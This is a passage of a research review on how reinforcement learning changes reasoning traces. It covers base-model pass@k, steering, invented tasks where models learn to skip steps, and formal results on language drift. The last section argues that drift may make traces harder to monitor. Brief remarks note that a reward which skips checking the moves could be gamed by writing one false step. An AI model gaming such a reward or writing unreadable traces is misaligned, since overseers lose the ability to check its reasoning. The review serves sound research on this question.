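Liu and colleagues conclude that length grows because of how the reward works, not because self-reflection emerges. But by their own account, some of the extra length comes from retries. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the model could already retry and that retrying earned it more reward during training. In a separate run on mathematics problems, still unfinished when they published, length again fell and then rose, but the number of reflective phrases didn't follow the same pattern.

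### Habits that help a model improve

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model writes, so a base model that rarely checks its work may have little to build on. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* tests this by training Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen showed all four habits the paper studies (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal) more often than Llama.

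To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on different texts before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the worked Countdown examples.

| What Llama learned from first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Countdown examples with backtracking and other habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Examples with the same habits but wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
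| Examples with an empty trace, or one filled with placeholder tokens | 30–35% |
| Mathematical web pages rich in the habits, rewritten as questions with worked reasoning | Roughly matched Qwen |
| Similar pages with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The placeholder result shows that extra length alone doesn't help. The result with wrong answers is more surprising. It suggests that the examples mainly taught Llama a way of searching, which reinforcement learning could then make accurate.

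Llama kept backtracking and verifying through training but used subgoals and backward reasoning less. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and listed one candidate after another until it found the answer. Its earlier traces had sounded more like a person talking through the puzzle.

The paper's claim that these habits are necessary for improvement is too strong. Zeng and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B improved a lot even though they rarely checked their work at the start of training. The link to human text is also indirect, because Claude wrote the examples and a Qwen model rewrote the web pages. In 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, backtracking and verification were infrequent.

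A model can also become much more reflective without any reward for successful reflection. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps using only the penalties on wrong answers, and left the question out when computing each update. The model then wrote 6.54 times as many reflective steps and 14.89 times as many changes of approach. Lowering the probability of each token in a wrong response raises the probability of the alternatives, which can include reconsidering an answer instead of committing to it. Further training eventually made the responses excessively long. Tan and colleagues call Qwen3-4B their base model, but if they used the released version, its earlier reasoning training could have produced these habits.

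### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions, including several from Zeng and colleagues' project. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

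This can happen if training makes a model much better at most problems and worse at a few. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, while the trained model might solve eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never. Training would then raise the average success rate with one attempt from 5% to 48%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model would solve 99.9% of the problems on average and the trained model only 80%. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Training raised both the number of problems that a model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

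A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Programming problems gave similar results, and a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. They also found long traces with self-reflection among the base model's correct traces for the hardest AIME 2024 problems.

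They also used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model on average per token, to test how likely the base model would have been to write the trained model's traces. By this measure, the trained model's traces looked like the base model's least surprising ones. The test used only two problems, and averaging can hide oddities that make a trace harder to read. If one token in a 1,000-token trace had a probability of one in a billion, perplexity would rise by only about 2%. The test is evidence that the traces are mostly ordinary for the base model, but it can't rule out a few strange words.

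By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use the ones it already has more often.

### What a number of attempts can detect

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

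$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 9.7% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

With 1,024 attempts, a researcher would almost certainly say that the base model can solve the problem in the first row, and probably that it can't solve the one in the second. With 100,000 attempts, the researcher would count both abilities as already present, even though the model is the same. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct trace. They reply that the base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number. Whether an ability counts as "already present" therefore depends on the number of attempts, and anyone who makes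 the claim should state that number.

Training samples far more responses than these tests do. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training, so a behaviour that appeared in one response in a million would have occurred about five times. That may be too few to establish the behaviour, but GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, so training could amplify one that an evaluation with 1,024 samples would probably miss.

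### Tasks the base model fails

The problems a model learns to solve through reinforcement learning are often ones it could nearly solve before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved them in 23.5% of single random attempts, and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also finds that short training mostly improves the formatting of answers, while sustained training adds a modest gain in reasoning.

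The main reply to Yue and colleagues comes from ProRL (2025), a method that trains models for much longer and on tasks where the base model does poorly. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles about two-dimensional figures made of letters. Such tasks are rare in pretraining text, so the base model has fewer useful solutions to sample.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the starting model couldn't fully solve any of 100 test problems from an invented family, even with 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, the model solved all 100. With no success in 12,800 attempts, the starting model's average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Rewarding only complete solutions would rarely have helped, because most groups of responses would have contained none to learn from. The starting model had already had instruction training, so the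 experiment doesn't compare a base model with its trained version.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had not heavily covered the task and the training problems were near the limit of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. Their result is therefore a good guide to the mathematics traces discussed so far, but it is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning could do on unfamiliar tasks.

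### Steering a base model

Counting successes doesn't show whether training changed how a model solves problems, so some researchers study its internal state. One technique, steering, adds a chosen direction to that state while the model writes, to make some behaviour more or less likely. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses steering to increase and decrease backtracking in distilled models.

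Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They sorted sentences from the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into a small number of recurring features. For each kind, they found a direction that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then wrote the trace. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal state to choose the kind of step and added the matching direction to the base model's internal activity.

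The table shows accuracy for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Grade-school problems: base / steered / trained | MATH500: base / steered / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 69.5% / 95.5% / 97.2% | 61.1% / 81.8% / 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 69.4% / 78.4% / 97.6% | 61.0% / 66.4% / 97.5% |
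| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% / 77.9% / 97.9% | 60.9% / 66.3% / 98.3% |

Across four sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero and three sets of problems, steering recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models. The researchers steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. The abstract gives 11% for distilled models, but that average seems to include QwQ, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Adding a random kind of step recovered only 20% to 28%, and random directions made the base model worse, so the choice of direction matters.

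Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation changes the steps themselves. The comparison at 32 billion parameters supports this well, because the gaps to be closed are nearly the same size. There are some reasons for caution:

- The reasoning model is still doing part of the work. It decides when to steer and towards what, and the researchers fitted the directions to its output.
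- Recovery was only 49% to 60% for the two largest Open-Reasoner-Zero models on the harder mathematics.
- All four models trained only with reinforcement learning came from one project and started from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data included a lot of synthetic text.
- Some of the recovered accuracy could come from better formatting, which accounted for most of the gain from short training in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*

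That last paper got a much weaker result from a similar experiment. Removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially reduced accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. One possible reason for the difference is that Venhoff and colleagues chose when to make each intervention.

Backtracking is harder to reconcile with the view that base models can already perform the reasoning steps. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derives a direction from a base model's activations that reliably makes the reasoning model backtrack. The same direction doesn't make the base model backtrack, and neither does one derived from the reasoning model. The paper suggests that both models represent a more abstract concept, perhaps one that only the reasoning model has learned to act on. The study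 concerns fine-tuning, whose effects Venhoff and colleagues also find hard to reproduce by steering.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the internal features of a base model with those of versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that belonged mainly to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer of these, and mostly changed how strongly the model used features it shared with the others.

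### Whether "not detectable early" means "new"

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) follows features through training and reports that some emerge. It trains separate copies of a model on easy problems (all eight of the base model's attempts succeed), medium ones (some succeed) and hard ones (none succeed). Five features emerged only with easy problems, four only with medium ones and 35 only with hard ones. The paper takes the 35 as a sign that hard problems can induce "qualitatively new" features linked to reasoning.

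The method can't really show that the features are new. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to a fully trained model and then applied it, unchanged, to earlier versions. The autoencoder is therefore tuned to what the model represents at the end of training, and may describe earlier activity poorly. A feature counts as emerging if its score rises strongly during training on one kind of problem and much less on the others. The score measures how much more active the feature is on a list of reasoning words than on other words. A feature could be present from the start at a low level and still meet this test.

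Many of the features that hard problems strengthened also have little to do with reasoning. They respond to things like connecting words, the letters that label points in geometry and the code for subscripts. Hard problems were the least useful for training, too. The model scored 65.0% on MATH500 after training on them alone, compared with 72.2% after training on the full set. When the base model almost never solves a problem, the few responses that earn a reward may be flukes. In one case, the model earned a reward for giving the correct angle in a geometry problem without showing any working. In another, the reference answer to a question about the total cost of some pills was the cost for a single day, so only a wrong answer could earn the reward.

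Sharpening can also produce traces that look new. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will write the whole solution 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but 1,024 samples from it would almost certainly not include the full solution.

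Whether a behavior is old or new therefore doesn't settle how human a trace is. Backtracking is rare in mathematical web text, so a model that backtracks in every response writes unlike most people, even if it learned every phrase from them. The same goes for language switching, which Li and colleagues saw increase during training. To tell whether a model has learned something absent from its pretraining data, researchers must know what those data contained, which is practical only for small models and tasks invented for the purpose.

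## Training experiments on invented tasks

When researchers train a small model from scratch on an invented task, they know exactly what its pretraining text contains, because a program generates all of it. If the model later writes a kind of step that the program never produced, it can't have copied that step. The program can also check every line the model writes, because the task has a complete set of rules.

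### An alphabet of 20 letters

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built such a task from an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more longer strings, for example q into "imr" or "nd". No two letters share a string, so the reverse move, a contraction, has only one possible result, and "imr" always contracts to q.

The pretraining text consisted of random chains of 5 to 50 moves with no goal. Each line gave a word, exactly one move (an expansion or contraction), and the resulting word, which began the next line.

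In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the program expanded a target letter several times, and the model had to contract the resulting word back to that letter. The reward was 1 if the response's lines had the right format, each line started from the word that ended the previous one, and the last letter was the target. Otherwise it was 0. The reward didn't depend on whether the moves in between followed the rules.

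Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and this limit set the difficulty. At difficulty 1, a solution that writes out every move fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one move too long, at difficulty 3 two moves, and so on up to difficulty 5. To solve the harder problems, the model usually has to fit more than one move into a line.

Suppose the limit is three moves and the model has to contract "bbimrgdg" to b. The rules it needs are imr → q, gd → j, bb → s and sqjg → b.

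| Way of solving it | Words written | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Every contraction written out | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b | 4 |
| Two separate contractions made at once | bbimrgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b | 3 |
| Two successive contractions joined | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → b | 3 |
| Both kinds of shortcut | bbimrgdg → bbqjg → b | 2 |

In the third row, the model goes straight from "bbqjg" to b without writing "sqjg". Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro contraction and the shortcut in the second row a parallel contraction. Both are valid because writing out the missing moves would give the same result.

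### From single moves to joined ones

Early in reinforcement learning, the model's successful responses consisted mostly of single contractions, which it became better at making. Macro contractions began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model found new macro contractions fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, it mostly reused macro contractions it had found earlier in training.

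Before this training, the model had 1,024 attempts at each problem, with only 16 problems at each difficulty level. It solved 62.5% of the problems at difficulty 1, 19% at difficulty 2, 6% at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after training it could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The pretrained model might have contracted some of the longer words with a higher token limit, so its zeros don't show that it was incapable. It had only read fully written chains, and a fully written solution can't fit in 256 tokens. The shortcuts, which were absent from the pretraining text, are better evidence of something new. Even these must have appeared in a few responses by chance, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model writes.

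The paper is inconsistent about whether the model sees the target letter. This matters because the reward doesn't check the moves. If the model knows the target, it could write one false move straight to it and get the full reward. Otherwise, it would have to guess among 20 letters. Either way, the trained model made few invalid contractions, so it wasn't succeeding mainly by cheating.

### Imitating its own correct answers

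Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct responses. Both methods used the same problems and the same check on the final answer. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and reinforcement learning overtook it, especially on the hardest problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many broke the rules.

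The difference probably comes from how the two methods treat wrong responses. Take a group of G responses of which n are correct. If some pattern appears in k⁺ of the correct responses and k⁻ of the wrong ones, GRPO's push on that pattern has the same sign as

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

The experiment used groups of four responses. Suppose two are correct, and an invalid move appears in one of the correct responses and both of the wrong ones. The fraction of correct responses containing the move, minus the fraction of wrong ones containing it, is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the move less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two correct responses, so it teaches the model to repeat the invalid move.

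This argument is simplified and ignores some parts of the GRPO objective. The paper also shows that the two methods would push the model in the same direction with unlimited samples, so the difference between them depends on small groups and many rounds of training. Still, the argument suggests that fine-tuning on a model's correct responses can preserve odd habits that happened to accompany success. Developers often do this fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did too, and this risk may be why it first removed the traces it found hard to read.

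### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

In the letter task, a shortcut is a fixed string, so the model could memorise the shortcuts that earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a released model about a hundred times larger, had to simplify circuits built from logic gates.

The exclusive-or gate (⊕) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any signal combined with itself gives 0, and any signal combined with 0 stays the same. Suppose a circuit has g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁. A trace with every step written out contains g₁ = 0 and then g₂ = A. A joined step gives g₂ = A directly.

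Qwen3-4B's training data probably covered logic gates, so the researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens. They taught the model what the tokens did through supervised fine-tuning on examples that removed one gate at a time, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. The limit was 128 tokens.

After fine-tuning, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose full solutions fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27 of 40 when it had to save one line, 20 when it had to save two, 6 when it had to save three and 4 when it had to save four. Each of these solutions used at least one valid joined step, and none relied on an invalid step.

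The researchers also tested whether the model could apply joined steps to new circuits. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and X and Y stand for any part of a circuit. None of the simplifications in the table appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

| Joined step | Did reinforcement learning require it? | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
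| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed with every problem, so Qwen3-4B can't have memorised strings. It also extended the idea to the third simplification, which resembles the first two because the part in brackets always has the same value. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it, although it is a standard law of logic that the model had almost certainly read. This failure suggests that the disguised gate names stopped it from relying on textbook knowledge.

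### Skipped steps in traces

These experiments show that a model can learn to skip steps that were always written out in the text it was trained on. The reward did not explicitly favor shortcuts, but the length limit made responses that used them more likely to succeed.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compare joined steps to the chunks in which expert chess players take in a position, and Ericsson and Simon found that people thinking aloud leave practised steps unsaid. A trace with joined steps may therefore be closer to an expert's speech than one that states every step. But human experts usually learn their shortcuts from one another, so a colleague can follow them, while a model's shortcuts depend on which combinations happened to succeed in its training. A reader who sees "bbqjg" turn into b has to work out that "sqjg" came in between, and this gets harder as the model skips more steps.

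Joined steps should spread mainly when a model is short of space. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had room for tens of thousands of tokens, and its traces grew longer. Other developers reward brevity. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, penalised a long response only if the model could already solve the problem and had produced a shorter solution. They trained only on mathematics, but traces also became shorter on other kinds of task, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. A shorter trace may contain joined steps or just fewer repeated checks, and token counts don't show which.

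### What pretraining has to supply

In the letter task, the model learned to join contractions only if its pretraining text contained long runs of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled these runs with a weight that made contractions more likely. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 with a weight of 1 and 4/7 with a weight of 4. A higher weight produces more contractions and longer runs of them.

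To separate these effects, they pretrained another model on text with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 produces, but fewer in a row. It behaved much like the model with a weight of 1, which never reliably learned to use joined moves. The model apparently needs pretraining examples of steps following one another before it can learn to combine them.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* studied a related question using story problems. The models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. A program generated a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or a film festival, so the same calculation could appear in different settings. Problems ranged from 2 to 20 arithmetic operations.

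In one experiment, nearly all the pretraining text was about zoos and covered the full range of difficulty. The rest was about schools and contained only two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, from easy to hard.

| Share of school problems in pretraining | Result on school problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1% | Little or no transfer from zoo problems |
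| 1% or more | Large gains, including on problems with 20 operations |

A model that had seen only tiny school problems could thus learn to solve long ones, as long as it had seen enough of the tiny ones. This suggests that reinforcement learning can build on skills that are rare in the pretraining data. It doesn't show that a handful of examples is enough, since one percent of 10 billion tokens is still about 100 million tokens of very simple arithmetic.

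The study also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues next-token prediction on harder, more relevant problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Imitation apparently gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, as DeepSeek's warm start was meant to do.

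To test whether the models were copying known patterns, the researchers compared the structures of correct solutions to school problems with those in zoo problems. For problems with up to 10 operations, the solutions mostly followed known patterns. For problems with 11 to 20 operations, more solutions had new structures, particularly when pretraining had included enough school problems.

This is weaker evidence of invention than it seems. A solution counts as correct only if it contains every step in the program's solution, so the problem largely determines the solution's structure. Long problems also have many more possible structures, so they are less likely to match one the model has seen. The measure shows that models can work through unfamiliar combinations of steps, but not that they find their own ways of solving problems. The scoring rule also counts a missing step as an error even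 if the answer is right, so the study couldn't have detected the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues found.

### An experiment that found nothing new

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose original pretraining data they didn't control. They invented an arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, as hours do on a clock, and symbols that change from problem to problem replace the digits. The model has to find either the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number, or the starting number that led to a given result.

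They fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five operations. One version was trained only on solutions that work forward through the list, another only on solutions that work backward from the end, and the third on a mixture. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length.

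| Strategies in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed model quickly learned to use the forward strategy when the starting number was known and the backward strategy when it wasn't. Neither of the other versions discovered the strategy it was missing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects and improves strategies that a model already has.

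The researchers also varied the mix of training problems. When 90% of the problems suited the forward strategy, about 90% of the responses used it. The researchers suggest that backtracking in reasoning models may spread in the same way, because training includes many problems on which it helps. If so, how often a model backtracks partly reflects which problems its developer chose.

Another test used problems with several parts, where the answer to one part fed into the next. If the fine-tuning examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could already solve the parts separately.

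This fits the letter task better than it first appears to, because in both experiments a model learned to combine steps only if it had already seen steps in sequence. Krishnamurthy and colleagues might also have missed joined steps. Their program sorted responses into forward and backward strategies, so it probably wouldn't have flagged a skipped line. They also stopped after 500 to 1,000 training steps, while joined moves in the letter task began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations. The counts aren't directly comparable because the models and settings differ, but the shorter runs may have ended before joined steps could appear.

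Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, claim that models learn new skills during reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their own result is in tension with this claim. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which might already have contained the combined skills.

### A chemistry model that started from zero

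In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in ordinary language and answers with a molecule or a reaction. One of its tasks is retrosynthesis, which means proposing a single reaction that would make a given molecule from ingredients that can be bought. In an early experiment without example traces, reinforcement learning alone took a model from no correct answers on this task to some.

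"No correct answers" can't mean that success was impossible. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, so the model must have produced a passing answer at some point. Answers were checked using another model's prediction of the reaction's product, so "correct" means that this prediction matched the target. It is harder to call the skill new here than in the letter task, because the base model had been trained on an unknown amount of chemistry.

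The finished ether0 did have a warm start. Narayanan and colleagues collected reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, had a smaller model shorten them, and trained ether0 on about 14,000 of the shortened versions. Many of the original traces had wrong answers, because DeepSeek-R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time on many tasks.

A language model rated nearly all of ether0's reasoning as good after this stage, but the quality of its traces fell during reinforcement learning. They began to contain invented chemicals, odd formatting, and Arabic or Cyrillic characters. Before the next round of fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the traces that a language model had rated as bad. This removed the Arabic characters and some other faults, but during the next round of reinforcement learning ether0 began using Cyrillic characters instead. The researchers eventually added a rule that removed all traces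 containing other scripts.

Filtering also raised accuracy by a few percentage points, so the odd text probably wasn't helping. But the filter removed rambling and ungrounded reasoning as well as foreign characters, so it's unclear how much removing each contributed to the gain.

Some new terms made sense. In one trace, ether0 worked out the structure of azaleatin but apparently couldn't name the compound, so it used the term "quercetin-C", meaning quercetin with an extra methyl group. A chemist could easily follow this. Experts who read ether0's traces found them generally coherent.

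### How far the results carry over

Some evidence suggests that skills learned on invented tasks transfer to real ones. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on questions about fictional worlds improved models' answers to real questions that require several facts. The improvement can't have come from recalling facts learned in that training, since the worlds were made up. Qwen3-4B's results on circuits also suggest that joined steps are not limited to tiny models.

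Other results show how much depends on the task:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained pretrained models on separate mathematical skills. They often did well on each skill but rarely managed to combine two, and they almost never solved problems that needed a new strategy.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough to teach the combination.
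- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the Countdown number puzzle. Models learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) before deeply nested ones, and they continued to struggle with nesting on the right, as in 20 − (3 × (7 − 2)).
- *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of string operations that the starting model almost never solved. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, while a supervised warm start reached about 40% and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

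The letter task differs most from ordinary language in its pretraining text, which contained no skipped steps. Textbooks, papers and forum posts often skip steps, so a large model that leaves out a line of algebra may be imitating mathematicians. The letter task shows that reinforcement learning can cause skipping without any such examples, but it can't show how much of the skipping in a large model comes from reinforcement learning.

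The length limits of 128 or 256 tokens were also so tight that a model that couldn't join steps was almost certain to fail on the harder problems. Few large models face limits this strict, although a penalty on long traces also encourages models to join steps. Researchers could measure the penalty's effect by training two copies of a large model, one with the penalty and one without, and counting how many operations each line contains as training goes on. If joined steps became more common only in the copy with the penalty, imitation of human writing would be a poor explanation for them.

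## Theory and training experiments on language drift

English has no complete set of rules, unlike the letter task, which is one reason Schoen and nostalgebraist could look at the same models and disagree about drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University define drift formally, prove three theorems about it and run an experiment on small models.

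They use "language drift" to mean new linguistic behaviour that is nonstandard, ungrammatical or sometimes unreadable. Their examples include gibberish in GPT-5's traces and the jargon that users call "Claudish", in which a Claude model writes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" instead of "Only owners can merge." They exclude cases where models repeat one token to exploit a learned reward, and are unsure whether language mixing counts, because bilingual people do it too.

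### Measuring the distance from human text

The definition compares two probability distributions over everything that could follow a question x, meaning every possible trace z paired with every possible answer y. P gives the probability that a person would write each pair, and π gives the model's probability. The drift of the model is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

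The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to π. For each text a person might write, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the human probability and the model's, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the human probability. The E at the front averages over questions. The result is 0 if the two distributions match, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people write.

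Suppose people open half of their solutions with "Let me see" and half with "First", while a model opens 90% with "First" and 10% with "Let me see". The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If the model's share of "First" rises to 99%, the divergence is 1.61. A model can drift far from human writing by this measure just by becoming less varied, even though its solutions stay readable.

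If another model writes nonsense half the time and exactly as people do the other half, every human text keeps half its usual probability, so the divergence is only about ln 2, or 0.69. By this definition, a model that ruins half its traces has drifted less than one that nearly always starts with "First". The divergence is averaged over human texts, so it mostly measures what the model has stopped writing and is barely affected by what it has started writing.

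Nobody can calculate P, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown. This is enough for proofs but not for measuring the drift of a real model.

### What reinforcement learning permits

In the theorems, a reinforcement learning run is any sequence of model versions in which the expected reward never falls, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A supervised fine-tuning run is any sequence in which the model never gets worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. The theorems assume that vocabulary and text length are finite and that every possible text has a nonzero probability. They do not depend on the algorithm or the size of each update.

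Theorem 1 is that drift during reinforcement learning has no upper limit:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RL}}) = \infty$$

Here "sup" means the smallest upper bound over all possible runs. To prove the result, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that answers every question correctly after writing the trace that people are least likely to write. They mix this model into the starting model in increasing proportions. The reward never falls, because the imaginary model is always right. The probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, so the divergence grows without limit.

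The proof shows that such runs are possible, but not how likely they are. Each run in it has only two versions of the model, the starting model and the blend, with a single jump between them, whereas real training makes thousands of small updates to what the model already writes. The proof would also work with an ordinary trace. A model that always recited the same textbook solution to a question would drift without limit, because it would stop writing all the other solutions that people write.

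Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning allows drift but does not necessarily cause it. They also cite RL's Razor, the argument that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model. Theorem 1 therefore supports Schoen's point that rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep word meanings fixed, but it does not support the further claim that they drift by default.

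Theorem 2 is that supervised fine-tuning does have a ceiling:

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{SFT}}) \le \gamma < \infty$$

The ceiling γ depends on the starting model and on how far the fine-tuning data are from human text. It is finite but can be enormous, because its formula includes the largest ratio, over all texts, of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the fine-tuning data. If each token of a 100-token solution is twice as probable in human writing as in the data, the ratio for that solution is 2¹⁰⁰, which puts γ above 10³⁰. A ceiling that high rules out nothing that could happen in practice. Because the ceiling depends on the data, a model fine-tuned on strange traces can also end up writing strange traces. The safety training that seems to have made o3's filler worse included fine-tuning of this kind.

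### Whether limiting drift must limit reward

Theorem 3 has the most serious implications for monitoring. Write R(π) for a model's expected reward. For every limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon} R(\pi)$$

The model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely answer. People sometimes give other answers, so its divergence from human text is infinite. Blending a little of this model into the highest-reward model within a given divergence limit raises the reward, so the blend must exceed that limit. Sullivan and Koller conclude that nobody can prevent drift while maximising reward, and suggest that developers may be unable to make traces easier to monitor without harming performance.

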